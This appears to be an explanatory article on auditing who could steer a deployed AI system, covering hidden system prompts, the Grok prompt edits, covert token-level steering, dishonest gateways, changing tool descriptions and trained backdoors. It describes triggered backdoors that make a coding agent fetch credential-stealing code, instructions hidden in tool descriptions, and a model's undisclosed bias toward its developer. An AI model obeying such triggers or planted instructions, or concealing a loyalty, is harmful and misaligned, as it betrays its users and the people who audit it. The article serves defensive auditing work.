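# Auditing who holds unexercised power to steer a deployed AI system

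## What does it mean to hold power over a deployed AI system without using it?

A deployed AI system is an AI model in regular use, together with the instructions, software and machines that produce its answers. Many parties can change such a system, including the company that runs the model, a firm that adapted it for a special purpose, the publisher of a software update, the maker of a chip, and a government that can give orders to any of them. At any given time, most of them are not doing so. Latent control is the unexercised ability to change how a deployed system behaves, and a holder is a person or organisation that has it. An audit of latent control tries to find the holders and work out what each of them could do. Two US courts have had to consider the question of latent control in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

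### From a message to an answer

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, follow one request through an imagined workplace chatbot for mental health support. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads all this and predicts a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan and the context to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and a formal report goes on file. A remark about a stressful moment can become a high-priority case this way without anyone making a mistake.

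The language model in that chain consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Software picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a system has a distribution of outputs for each input, meaning all the possible answers and the probability of each.

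The developer first sets the model's weights by training it. Others may then adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint work in which the provider supplies the base model and the computing, while the customer supplies data and expertise. Sometimes the result is an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded on top of the base model.

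Before the employee's message reaches the weights, the application usually puts a system prompt in front of it, with instructions about tone, subject and what to refuse. The application's developer writes most of these instructions, and the user normally doesn't see them. Filters may block or rewrite text on its way in or out, and settings control things like how much randomness the software allows.

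The host is the company or team that runs the model on its machines and returns the answers. It may be the developer, a cloud company or the application's owner. A gateway may sit between the application and the host. It passes requests and answers along and can choose among several hosts. The application identifies its host only by an address, and as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, a provider can change the model behind that address without changing the address, so the application's code keeps working with a different model.

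The servers and chips beneath all of this run firmware, low-level software that starts before the operating system. Manufacturers write it and server owners install it. New versions of firmware, programs and weights arrive through update channels, and two cryptographic tools, hashes and signing keys, control which updates a machine accepts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash, so anyone who kept the approved file's hash can detect the change, but the hash doesn't show who made it. A signing key is a secret number that a publisher uses to mark software as approved, and machines that trust the publisher accept any software with that mark. Signatures keep out software from strangers, but they also give a great deal of power to whoever has the key, particularly since updates, according to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model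 for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), often spread automatically and without manual review.

The served configuration is everything that shapes an answer at a given moment, from system prompt to firmware. Neumann and Singh observe that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages, so usually nobody sees the whole. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect the model, but the software around it can stay closed.

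### A definition

A holder has latent control if some action open to them, needing no one else's consent, would change the distribution of outputs for at least some inputs. In symbols, $h$ has latent control when

$$\exists\, a \in A_h,\ \exists\, x \in X:\quad P_a(\cdot \mid x) \neq P_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

The holder $h$ is a person, an organisation or a group acting together. The set $A_h$ contains every action $a$ that $h$ can take without anyone else's agreement, and the set $X$ contains every input $x$ that the system might receive. $P_0(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to $x$ if $h$ does nothing, and $P_a(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution once $h$ has done $a$. The dot stands for any answer, the bar means "given", and $\exists$ means "there is at least one".

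Taken literally, the sign $\neq$ is too sensitive, because moving a model to another type of chip can alter how it rounds numbers and shift a few probabilities by amounts no user would notice. An auditor needs a way to measure how much an action changes the system's answers, and a threshold for how much change counts. One standard measure is total variation distance, the most that the action changes the probability of any set of answers. Suppose a system recommends a certain pension fund in 50 of every 100 answers, and one new line in the system prompt raises that to 90. The distance is then at least 0.4.

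Shutdown is the limiting case because it makes the largest possible change to a system's outputs while giving the least control over their content. If silence counts as an output, it has probability 1 for every input after a shutdown. The distance then reaches its maximum of 1 if the system always answered before. Yet someone who has only the off switch cannot choose a single word of any answer.

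The clause about consent determines who has latent control in several awkward cases. An engineer whose edits need a colleague's approval has it only jointly with that colleague. A user who rewords their own question does not have it, because they are only sending a different $x$. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a system that only a secret phrase or key can trigger. Someone who knows the phrase has latent control if they can slip it into a document the system reads, because this changes the answer to somebody else's question.

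Control is direct when the holder's own action alters the served configuration, as when a host replaces the weights. It is derived when the holder works through power over someone or something that has direct control. A parent company has derived control through the subsidiary it can instruct, and a government through the host it can order. Pettit (2026) argues in *Domination and Subordination* that attaching a penalty to an option interferes with a choice. On that view, a government that can punish a host for refusing should still be counted as having derived control, even though the host has to agree. A request that the host can refuse without penalty gives no derived control.

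Political scientists have long defined power by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses Brian Barry's definition of power as an ability to change outcomes from what they would have been "in the direction he desires". Latent control does not require that the change be a desired one. A vendor still has latent control over users if its only possible intervention is a clumsy update that makes the answers worse. Barry also defines luck, as the chance of getting what you want without trying. An advertiser delighted with a chatbot's answers may have power over it or may just be lucky, and an auditor cannot tell which by asking who benefits.

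### Having a power and using it

The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in a 1987 book that power is a dispositional concept. To say that someone has a power is to say what they could bring about if they chose, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, builds on Morriss and follows Anthony Kenny in separating two errors. The exercise fallacy equates a power with its use, as political scientists did when they measured power by counting who won decisions. The vehicle fallacy equates a power with the equipment for it, and Lukes's example is American military superiority in Vietnam. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, notes that Lukes had come to admit that the concept of power in his first edition was flawed.

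An auditor who looks for power by listing the people who made past changes commits the exercise fallacy. Counting passwords and signing keys instead is the vehicle fallacy, because a key that no machine still accepts gives its holder no power. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that counting resources is not a fallacy if they are measured relationally, as the power of money depends on how much everyone else has. That seems right for an audit. A key and the list of machines that accept it describe a power rather well, so a control inventory (the list of holders that an audit produces) should record both.

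Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. As Lukes explains it, ableness is what someone can do under present conditions, while ability is what they can do across a range of ordinary conditions. An engineer whose account is suspended until Monday has the ability to change the system but lacks the ableness. The formula captures ableness when applied to a single moment. An audit meant to stay valid for a year has to apply it to the conditions likely to arise in that year.

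Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that nearly all such definitions are circular, since "can" already means "has the power to". The formula does not fully avoid this problem, because $A_h$ is the set of actions "open to" the holder. The problem is minor for an audit, which can determine that set from concrete facts such as who knows the password and whose updates the server accepts. But the circularity makes the formula closer to a test for power than to an account of what power is.

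In Lukes's summary of Morriss, people talk about power for three purposes, each of which has a counterpart in an audit and gives a reason to care about power that nobody uses. The first is practical, as when a security team wants to know whom an attacker would bribe. The second is to assign responsibility, where showing that you lacked the power works like an alibi. A developer uses this defense when it says it cannot alter a model it has delivered. The third is to judge an arrangement as a whole, including how far it leaves some people at the mercy of others.

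Philip Pettit has done the most to develop that last concern. In the republican tradition he defends, the test case is the slave of a kindly master. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, grant that such a slave may be better off than the slave of a cruel master, but hold that both suffer domination, because the kind treatment lasts only as long as the master stays well disposed. In Pettit's modern version, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out on politics lets the worker speak freely at election time, but the worker still speaks only with the employer's permission.

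A hospital whose AI system works well because the host leaves it alone is in a similar position. Lovett and Pettit require protection that would hold even if the powerful party's preferences changed, so it is not enough that the host is unlikely to meddle. An auditor can therefore ask what would stop a power holder from interfering after a takeover, a change of government or a quarrel with the customer. A promise not to interfere is weak evidence of such protection. Vetter remarks in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that refraining from an action presupposes the ability to perform it, so a company that promises not to change a model concedes that it could.

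The analogy with domination is limited, because domination is a wrong done to people and Lovett and Pettit locate it in *uncontrolled* power. A host needs some latent control to repair faults, and with good outside checks its power may be unobjectionable. Pettit also holds that someone who does not know they have the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. An audit should include such holders anyway. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* warns that access keys can stay valid after a model is retired, and a firm that has forgotten such a key could find it in its old files and use it. The inventory should list that firm and note that it seems unaware of the key.

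### Does everybody have some?

If remote possibilities count, everyone holds power over a deployed AI system, since anyone might bribe an engineer, win an election or learn to break into servers. Republican theory faces the same problem. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that the customers of any café could band together and throw you out, and so dominate you on Pettit's principles. Lovett and Pettit reply that people have a joint ability only when they share an awareness of what they want to do and of a way to do it together. Two strangers who live beside a park, each secretly willing to attack a jogger, therefore have no joint power over her. White customers in a café in the segregated American South did have joint power over a Black visitor, because each knew that the rest would help eject the visitor.

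That is a good rule for groups. If any two of three employees can sign a software release, and they have a routine for doing so, each pair is a holder. The rule excludes three strangers who each happen to know part of a password. But Lovett and Pettit concede that some groups could easily meet the conditions they lack, and the rule doesn't cover the lone burglar. It is therefore better to treat latent control as a matter of degree and grade each holder by six attributes. The table applies them to two imagined holders.

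| Attribute | What it records | Engineer who may edit the system prompt alone | Outsider who would have to steal that engineer's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whose answers, and to which inputs, the holder could change, and by how much | All users of one application | The same, once inside |
| Effort | The money, skill, time and access needed before the action can succeed | Minutes | Perhaps weeks, and it may fail |
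| Speed | The time from the decisive step to the first changed answer | Seconds or minutes | The same |
| Notice to others | Who would find out without the holder's help, and how soon | Colleagues who read the edit history | Security staff who spot the login |
| Reversibility | Whether someone else can restore the earlier configuration, and how quickly | Easy: put the old text back | Easy, after someone finds the change |
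| Number of people needed | The fewest who must cooperate | One | One |

The main difference between the outsider and the engineer is how much effort each needs to steer the system, which is why one stolen password matters so much. A change to the configuration can be reversed, but nobody can take back an answer that a doctor has already acted on.

Auditors have reason to hesitate before adding the six grades into one score. Lukes argues that comparing people's overall power always requires a value judgement about which outcomes matter more. For example, there is no natural way to rank a holder who can slightly slant every answer against one who can rewrite the answers to one question. One holder clearly outranks another only when they are at least as strong on all six attributes and stronger on at least one. An auditor also has to choose how remote a possibility can be and still stay on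 the list, and should state that cutoff because a different one gives a different list.

Grading presupposes that the auditor has found the holders, and the system's behaviour is a poor guide to who they are. Two systems can have identical served configurations even if a single engineer can replace the weights of one overnight, while replacing the weights of the other takes five people and a public notice. Until somebody acts, both systems give the same distribution of answers to every input. No number of questions will tell them apart, because questions sample $P_0$ and the difference is in $A_h$. A backdoor is a partial exception, since it is already in the system, but a tester sees it only by hitting on the trigger. Even good records can miss unused powers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging who submitted each model update and checking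 the signature on the new weights. This would identify everyone who has used the update channel, but not someone who has had the right to use it for three years and never has.

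## Who can change a model's answers while it runs, without touching its weights?

A user's question usually reaches the model as a small part of a much longer text, which also includes instructions, retrieved documents and a list of tools the model may use. Anyone who can edit any part of that text can change the answer. Other people control the surrounding software, including which model receives the text. None of them has to retrain a model, and most of their changes take effect at the next request.

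| Layer | Who can edit it | How soon an edit takes effect | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The developer's staff | At the next request after release | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the text |
| Host's added instructions, settings, filters and routing | The host's engineers | At the next request, or after a restart | A model name that the host itself supplies |
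| Application's system prompt | The application's developer, and anyone with access to its settings | At the next request or the next release | Usually nothing |
| Gateway | Its operator, and anyone who breaks in | At the next request | An answer and a usage count, and the operator can edit both |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can write to the source | The next time the software fetches them | Sometimes a link |
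| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The next time the application loads the tool list | Often an approval screen, but only at installation |

### Instructions the user does not see

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the instructions as a stack. The model's developer writes the top layer, the company that built the application adds its own, and the user's message comes last. OpenAI's published rules, for instance, rank OpenAI's messages above the application's and the application's above the user's. If an application starts treating some customers worse, the company that built it can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the developer's prompt (which it normally can't see), or the combination of the two.

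A host that did not develop the model can also add text, and a host running somebody else's published weights can decide what the top layer of instructions contains. Asking the model to recite its instructions does not reliably reveal them. For example, Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI models, offers customers a sample prompt that tells the model to decline such requests.

Neumann and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a fact about the user appears in the system prompt or in the user's message. They tested six commercial models, one large and one small from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The fact was the user's membership in one of 50 groups, such as Christians, union leaders or people with a chronic illness. Control runs omitted it.

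In one experiment, each model wrote 200 words about every one of the 50 groups for every kind of user. Separate software then scored how negative each description was. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to a user from group $i$, the spread

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

shows how far the description of group $j$ depends on who is reading it. The researchers averaged this over all the groups and subtracted the average for the user's message from the average for the system prompt. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It was smaller for the small models, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who keep an unequal system going. When the user's own message said the same thing, the model described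 centrists as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

In the other experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, on topics such as loans, disaster relief and organ transplants. In five of the six models, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than naming it in the user's message. Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second- and third-ranked transplant patients when the word "Black", which described the user and not any of the patients, was moved between the system prompt and the user's message.

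The two versions differed in more than position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in keeping with the user's identity, while the user's message just said "I am" and named the group, so part of the gap may come from that extra instruction. This makes little difference to an auditor, because either way, whoever writes the system prompt can change how a model ranks patients by adding a sentence or two that the user never sees.

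The person who writes a prompt may not foresee its effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists it as one of three changes that had made answers worse in Claude Code and two related products. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a conversation. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so an auditor who tested the models that way would have missed these problems.

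Anthropic released that instruction, found the fault and removed it within four days. This speed is the main argument for letting developers keep this power. When people discover a new way to misuse a model, an extra instruction or filter can block it the same day, while retraining takes far longer. Developers also rewrite prompts because models improve. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that Claude Code's system prompt recently shrank by 80%, as newer models can do worse with long lists of prohibitions. Customers can learn little about a rewritten prompt from an audit that approved the old one.

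### The unauthorised edit to Grok

On 14 May 2025, people who asked the chatbot Grok about ordinary subjects such as business software began to get replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, Grok's developer, xAI, said in a statement that VentureBeat printed that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its policies, and it had reversed the edit by the time of the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

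xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. It said in its statement that this process "was circumvented", but did not explain how, name the person, or give the exact text of the edit. Grok generated a reply blaming a rogue employee, but that is poor evidence, since a chatbot has no record of who edited its prompt and could have picked up the story from posts on X.

The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for politically slanted answers in February. In a post he later deleted, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI's written policy required a reviewer for prompt edits, but an employee who knew a way round the review could make one alone. An auditor who relied on the policy would have overestimated how many people it took to change the prompt.

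xAI promised three changes in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each edit. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And a team working around the clock would respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Less than two months after these promises, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports complaints about the results, but people could at least read that instruction. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds Grok its instructions went live. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes replies that contained Nazi references, some of them unprompted by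 users. The update was active for 16 hours, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. xAI blamed several instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". It also said, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

xAI only partly kept its promise to publish the prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the offending sentence was missing from the public history of Grok's prompts. xAI copied prompts to the public site by hand, so the public text could differ from the text in use. Sixteen hours was also a long time for the monitoring team to deal with a fault that anybody on X could see. The promised review is harder to judge. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, so either someone approved it without spotting the danger, or changes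 to that part of the software didn't need the same approval.

xAI said that it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system, and it published the new prompt. In March 2026 X was investigating Grok again over racist posts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Those posts answered users' prompts, and no report of a prompt edit has emerged, so the episode says little about whether the review now works.

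### What a host can do without adding a word

Hidden instructions leave some traces. They take up space in the text the model reads, they can add to the word count on a bill, and a clever user may get the model to repeat them. A host can also change the model's answers using methods that leave no text.

One is to alter the choice of words. Let $p(w)$ be the model's probability for $w$ as the next piece of text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes what happens if the host adjusts these probabilities with a scoring rule of its own before its software picks a piece:

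$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}}{\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda s(v)}}$$

The score $s(w)$ is high for pieces that the host favours, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the host pushes towards them. Dividing by the sum over all possible pieces $v$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a purchasing assistant would name a certain supplier 20% of the time. If $\lambda s$ is 1.5 for that supplier and 0 for everything else, the supplier's numerator grows by a factor of about 4.5 and its probability rises to 53%. The assistant still names other suppliers nearly half the time, so no single answer looks odd.

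Camargo calls the commercial version of this *probability placement*, after product placement in films. It does not require false statements. A model asked about a proposed regulation can stress either consumer protection or compliance costs, and both answers may be accurate. A host that makes one answer more likely influences opinion across many conversations.

Outputs alone cannot reveal where such a slant comes from. Camargo proves this in a few lines. Take any set of probabilities $q(w)$ that the host would like to produce, and let

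$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

Putting this into the earlier formula gives $p'(w) = q(w)$, as long as the original model gives some probability, however small, to every piece that $q$ allows. A second company could build $q(w)$ into its model's weights and use a host that changes nothing. Both services would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so an auditor could not tell which one has an interfering host by asking them questions.

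The proof shows that such a scoring rule exists, but not that it is easy to build. To copy another model's answers exactly, a host would need to know $q$ for every possible conversation, and the obvious way to get it is to run the other model. A crude rule that favours one company's name is much simpler to build. Camargo also grants that timing measurements, access to the raw probabilities or an inspection of the host's machines could expose a rule like this.

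The paper presents undisclosed steering as something hosts could do, and does not report finding one that has. But companies already use the technique openly for statistical watermarking, which nudges the choice of words into a pattern that software can later detect and so helps identify text written by AI. Google developed SynthID-Text to do this on a large scale. A host that runs a watermark therefore already has software that influences the choice of words, and would only have to replace the scoring rule to steer answers.

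A host can also intervene earlier, while the model is still computing the probabilities. The model first produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and adding a fixed pattern to them can push an answer towards a topic or an attitude. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) recommends this method as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, but it doesn't always work, and the host has to search for a suitable strength. The researchers trained software to predict from the first few words whether an attempt would succeed, and it scored about 0.7 on unfamiliar concepts, where 1 is perfect. For now, an instruction in plain English is probably easier to use for most purposes, though it is also easier to discover.

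Replacing the model takes less skill than either kind of steering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes *substitution*, in which every request goes to another model, from *dilution*, in which only a fraction does. The replacement may be a compressed copy of the original, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. Such a copy has different weights, but the developer's own file is unchanged and the customer still sees the same model name. A misconfigured server, a wish to save money or dishonesty can each lead to a customer's requests going to a different model.

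Hosts have good reasons to want most of these powers. Sending requests to a second model keeps a service running when the first is overloaded. Compression can make a large model affordable. Filters let a host stop a criminal from using the service without waiting for the developer. Customers may have agreed to all this in the contract, but they usually can't tell whether a particular change falls within what they agreed to.

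### Gateways and resellers

A gateway operator has many of the host's powers without owning any model. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the gateway checks the customer's password, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credentials and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back and records the usage. Encryption protects messages travelling to and from the gateway, but the operator can read and edit everything inside it.

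Businesses accept this because one gateway account gives them access to many companies' models, and the gateway can switch to another provider if one fails. OpenRouter, a large gateway, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Other gateways sell access at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable.

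Some scientists buy from the least transparent sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. The team tested three popular resellers in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 model offerings the team checked, 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model by its style of answering.

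*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, collecting 275 answers for each model. The researchers trained software on answers from the official services and used it to estimate what share of a gateway's answers came from the advertised model. The software correctly classified 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the estimated share was 89% or more for five and 13% for the lowest. Some gateways also seemed to lose the beginning of long conversations. With GPT-4o, the official service retained a user's details near the end of all five test conversations, while one gateway did so in only one. The researchers found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' public documents.

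The most recent study suggests that the problem persists with newer models. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 gateways. They chose questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten low-priced gateways differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is tentative. At the worst gateway, answers sold as Claude Opus 5 were right 41% of the time, while the official service got every question right.

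A lower score doesn't prove that the gateway used a different model. In an early trial, Wu and colleagues removed one instruction about refusals from the prompt, and Claude's score rose from 6 out of 40 to 20 out of 40. A sentence hidden in the prompt can therefore lower a score as much as a cheaper model can. Filters can also lower a score. At one gateway, Claude Opus 5 refused harmless questions in 29 of 135 answers, compared with one from the official service.

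Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. One gateway that charged the official price had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points short in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The gateway may have begun to send part of its traffic to an older model, which would explain these results, but the researchers could not confirm this. An auditor who tested the gateway only in the first round would have found no problem.

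For the same question, the official service counted 36 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), while two gateways each reported 4,416. The gateways' operators may have added a long hidden prompt before the question or inflated the count. At one gateway with a similar surplus, Wu and colleagues were able to compare the reported usage with the account balance, and found that customers were paying for the extra tokens.

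When a model works as an agent, software carries out the actions it proposes, so anyone who can edit its answers can change what the software does. A coding agent may run commands with all the authority of the programmer who started it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways and 400 free ones. Nine, eight of them free, inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from the researchers. Honest operators can also expose their customers. When the team deliberately leaked a key and set up poorly protected decoys, other people's traffic soon flowed through them, including 440 coding sessions that contained 99 credentials.

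Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers to questions about code and software setup. The two results do not necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues caught about 2% of their gateways inserting code. If the same share held among the gateways in the later study, a sample of 20 would contain no offender about 65% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found two gateways with triggers that help to evade detection, and the later study's short, harmless requests might not have activated such triggers. Wu and colleagues did find a separate problem in the first round, when four gateways returned requests to use a tool even though the researchers had switched tools off. This happened 30 times, 24 of them through a single gateway, but did not recur in the second round.

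### Documents and tools that change after approval

Many applications look things up before they answer. A hospital's assistant might search the hospital's treatment guidelines and paste the most relevant page above a nurse's question. Anyone who can edit that page has latent control over the answer, including people who don't think their work involves AI. If the assistant searches the open web, the owner of every site it might find has this control too. Applications look things up so that edits to the source can change their answers. A corrected guideline reaches the nurse at once, without any change to the model.

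Whoever runs a server that provides tools to a model can also steer its answers. Most applications now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server, which may belong to a company or a hobbyist, sends the application a list of tools with a description of each. The application passes these descriptions to the model so that it can choose a tool. The descriptions are meant as documentation, but they become part of the prompt, and the model may follow an instruction hidden in one. The user or an administrator typically approves the server once. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that current applications do not alert anyone if a description changes after that.

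Such changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. About half had changed what they advertised, and 41% had done so silently, keeping the same names while changing a description or an address. Most of these edits may well be harmless rewording. The 370 servers whose address moved to a different host are more worrying, because a user's data could now be going to another company's machine. The protocol does not notify applications that have already installed a server of such a move.

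The registry provides only partial evidence because it does not record the tool descriptions themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools directly and found that 32.5% of the original ones had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared or become obsolete. Recording the version number at the time of approval helps only if the number changes when the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this by repeatedly sending identical requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, but every server still reported the same version number.

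An application can do better by keeping a hash of each approved description and refusing to load a different one. This would catch a rewritten description, but not a server that changes its behavior while keeping its description the same. *ProbeID* proposes repeating a few test requests before each use and comparing the answers with those recorded at approval. In a trial where servers turned hostile after approval, these checks cut the share of corrupted tool calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. They offer little protection against a server that waits for a particular customer or question before misbehaving, because the operator can answer every test request correctly until then.

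## Can whoever trained or fine-tuned a model keep control after delivering it?

The trainer of a model can teach it to behave well until it reads a secret phrase, and then to do something the trainer chose. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so the phrase still works when the buyer runs the model on its own machines with no connection to the trainer. The trainer only has to get the phrase into something the model reads, such as an email or a source file.

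Running a model on one's own machines or through a third-party host keeps data off the developer's servers, but it doesn't change anything the developer trained the model to do. Many organisations run a model themselves to keep its developer out. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Western companies that assume they are safe because they run Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) on their own machines or through Western hosts.

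### How a trigger differs from a login

Someone with remote access can log in and do things that nobody had thought of at delivery, but the owner can stop this by changing the passwords or disconnecting the system from the network. A trigger trained into the model needs no login, so the owner has no access to revoke. Whoever plants it usually has to decide during training what it will do, but some triggers are broader. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr trained models to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared, which lets whoever plants such a trigger decide later what to ask for.

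Triggers have drawbacks for their authors too. An author may never learn whether a trigger phrase worked, can't withdraw it, and shares its power with anyone else who discovers it. If the trigger is a date, the author has no decision left to make after delivery.

A standing hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to favour some person or organisation, and it operates without a trigger. For example, a purchasing assistant might rate its developer's products a little too highly in every comparison. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. In the formula for latent control, a loyalty is already part of $P_0$, the system's ordinary behaviour. Whoever plants one is therefore already using power, and the beneficiary has latent control afterwards only if they can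 still direct the model, for example by publishing wishes that it will look up and follow. An audit should cover loyalties anyway, because they leave the customer just as badly off as latent control would.

| | Remote access | Trigger phrase | Standing hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder does after delivery | Logs in | Gets the phrase into text that the model reads | Nothing |
| Whether the holder can choose a new behaviour | Yes | Only if the trigger makes the model obey further instructions | Usually not |
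| How the owner can end it | Change the passwords or disconnect the machine | Replace the weights, or retrain them and hope | The same |
| Where it leaves traces | Login records | An odd phrase in the input, if the owner keeps inputs | A slant across many ordinary answers |

A model can pick up a preference for its developer from ordinary training, so finding a bias does not show that somebody put it there deliberately. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting if the user said they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect, and Claude did not disclose the bias. A hidden loyalty would look like this from outside, but nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone at Anthropic intended it.

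### Who could plant one

The original developer has the best opportunity to keep control of a model after delivery, since it chooses the data and runs the training. The Pentagon raised this possibility about Anthropic's models in their court dispute. An insider could also build in such control without the developer's knowledge. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. This was sabotage, not a backdoor, but it shows that a junior employee can have enough access to affect training.

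People who modify a published model and share the result are another group. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Everybody who downloads one of these models is trusting an edit made by a stranger. Most of the uploaders are individuals, and some of their models have been downloaded millions of times.

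*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, reports a test of how much such a stranger could do. Prince Chaddha and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with about 7 billion weights on 625 examples, 125 of which contained the trigger, then connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model output an instruction for the agent to fetch and run a program that stole the project's credentials in all 50 test prompts with the trigger, and output the correct action in all 50 without it. The experiment cost less than $50. Fifty successes in a row still leave room for a failure rate of up to about 6%, but a customer's own tests would be unlikely to reveal a problem of this kind.

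ProjectDiscovery's model combines a trigger with remote control. The weights contain only a web address, and whoever controls that address can replace the program hosted there months after delivery. An auditor would have to list that person as a holder, even if someone else trained the model. The system's owner could stop this theft by blocking the agent from contacting unknown addresses, but that would not stop a backdoor that works through the model's answers alone.

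The backdoor is also hard to remove. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that it fits in an adapter with about 43 million weights, or 0.6% of the base model. Switching off the layers where it was most concentrated only reduced its success rate from 100% to 77%.

### What a supplier of training data can do

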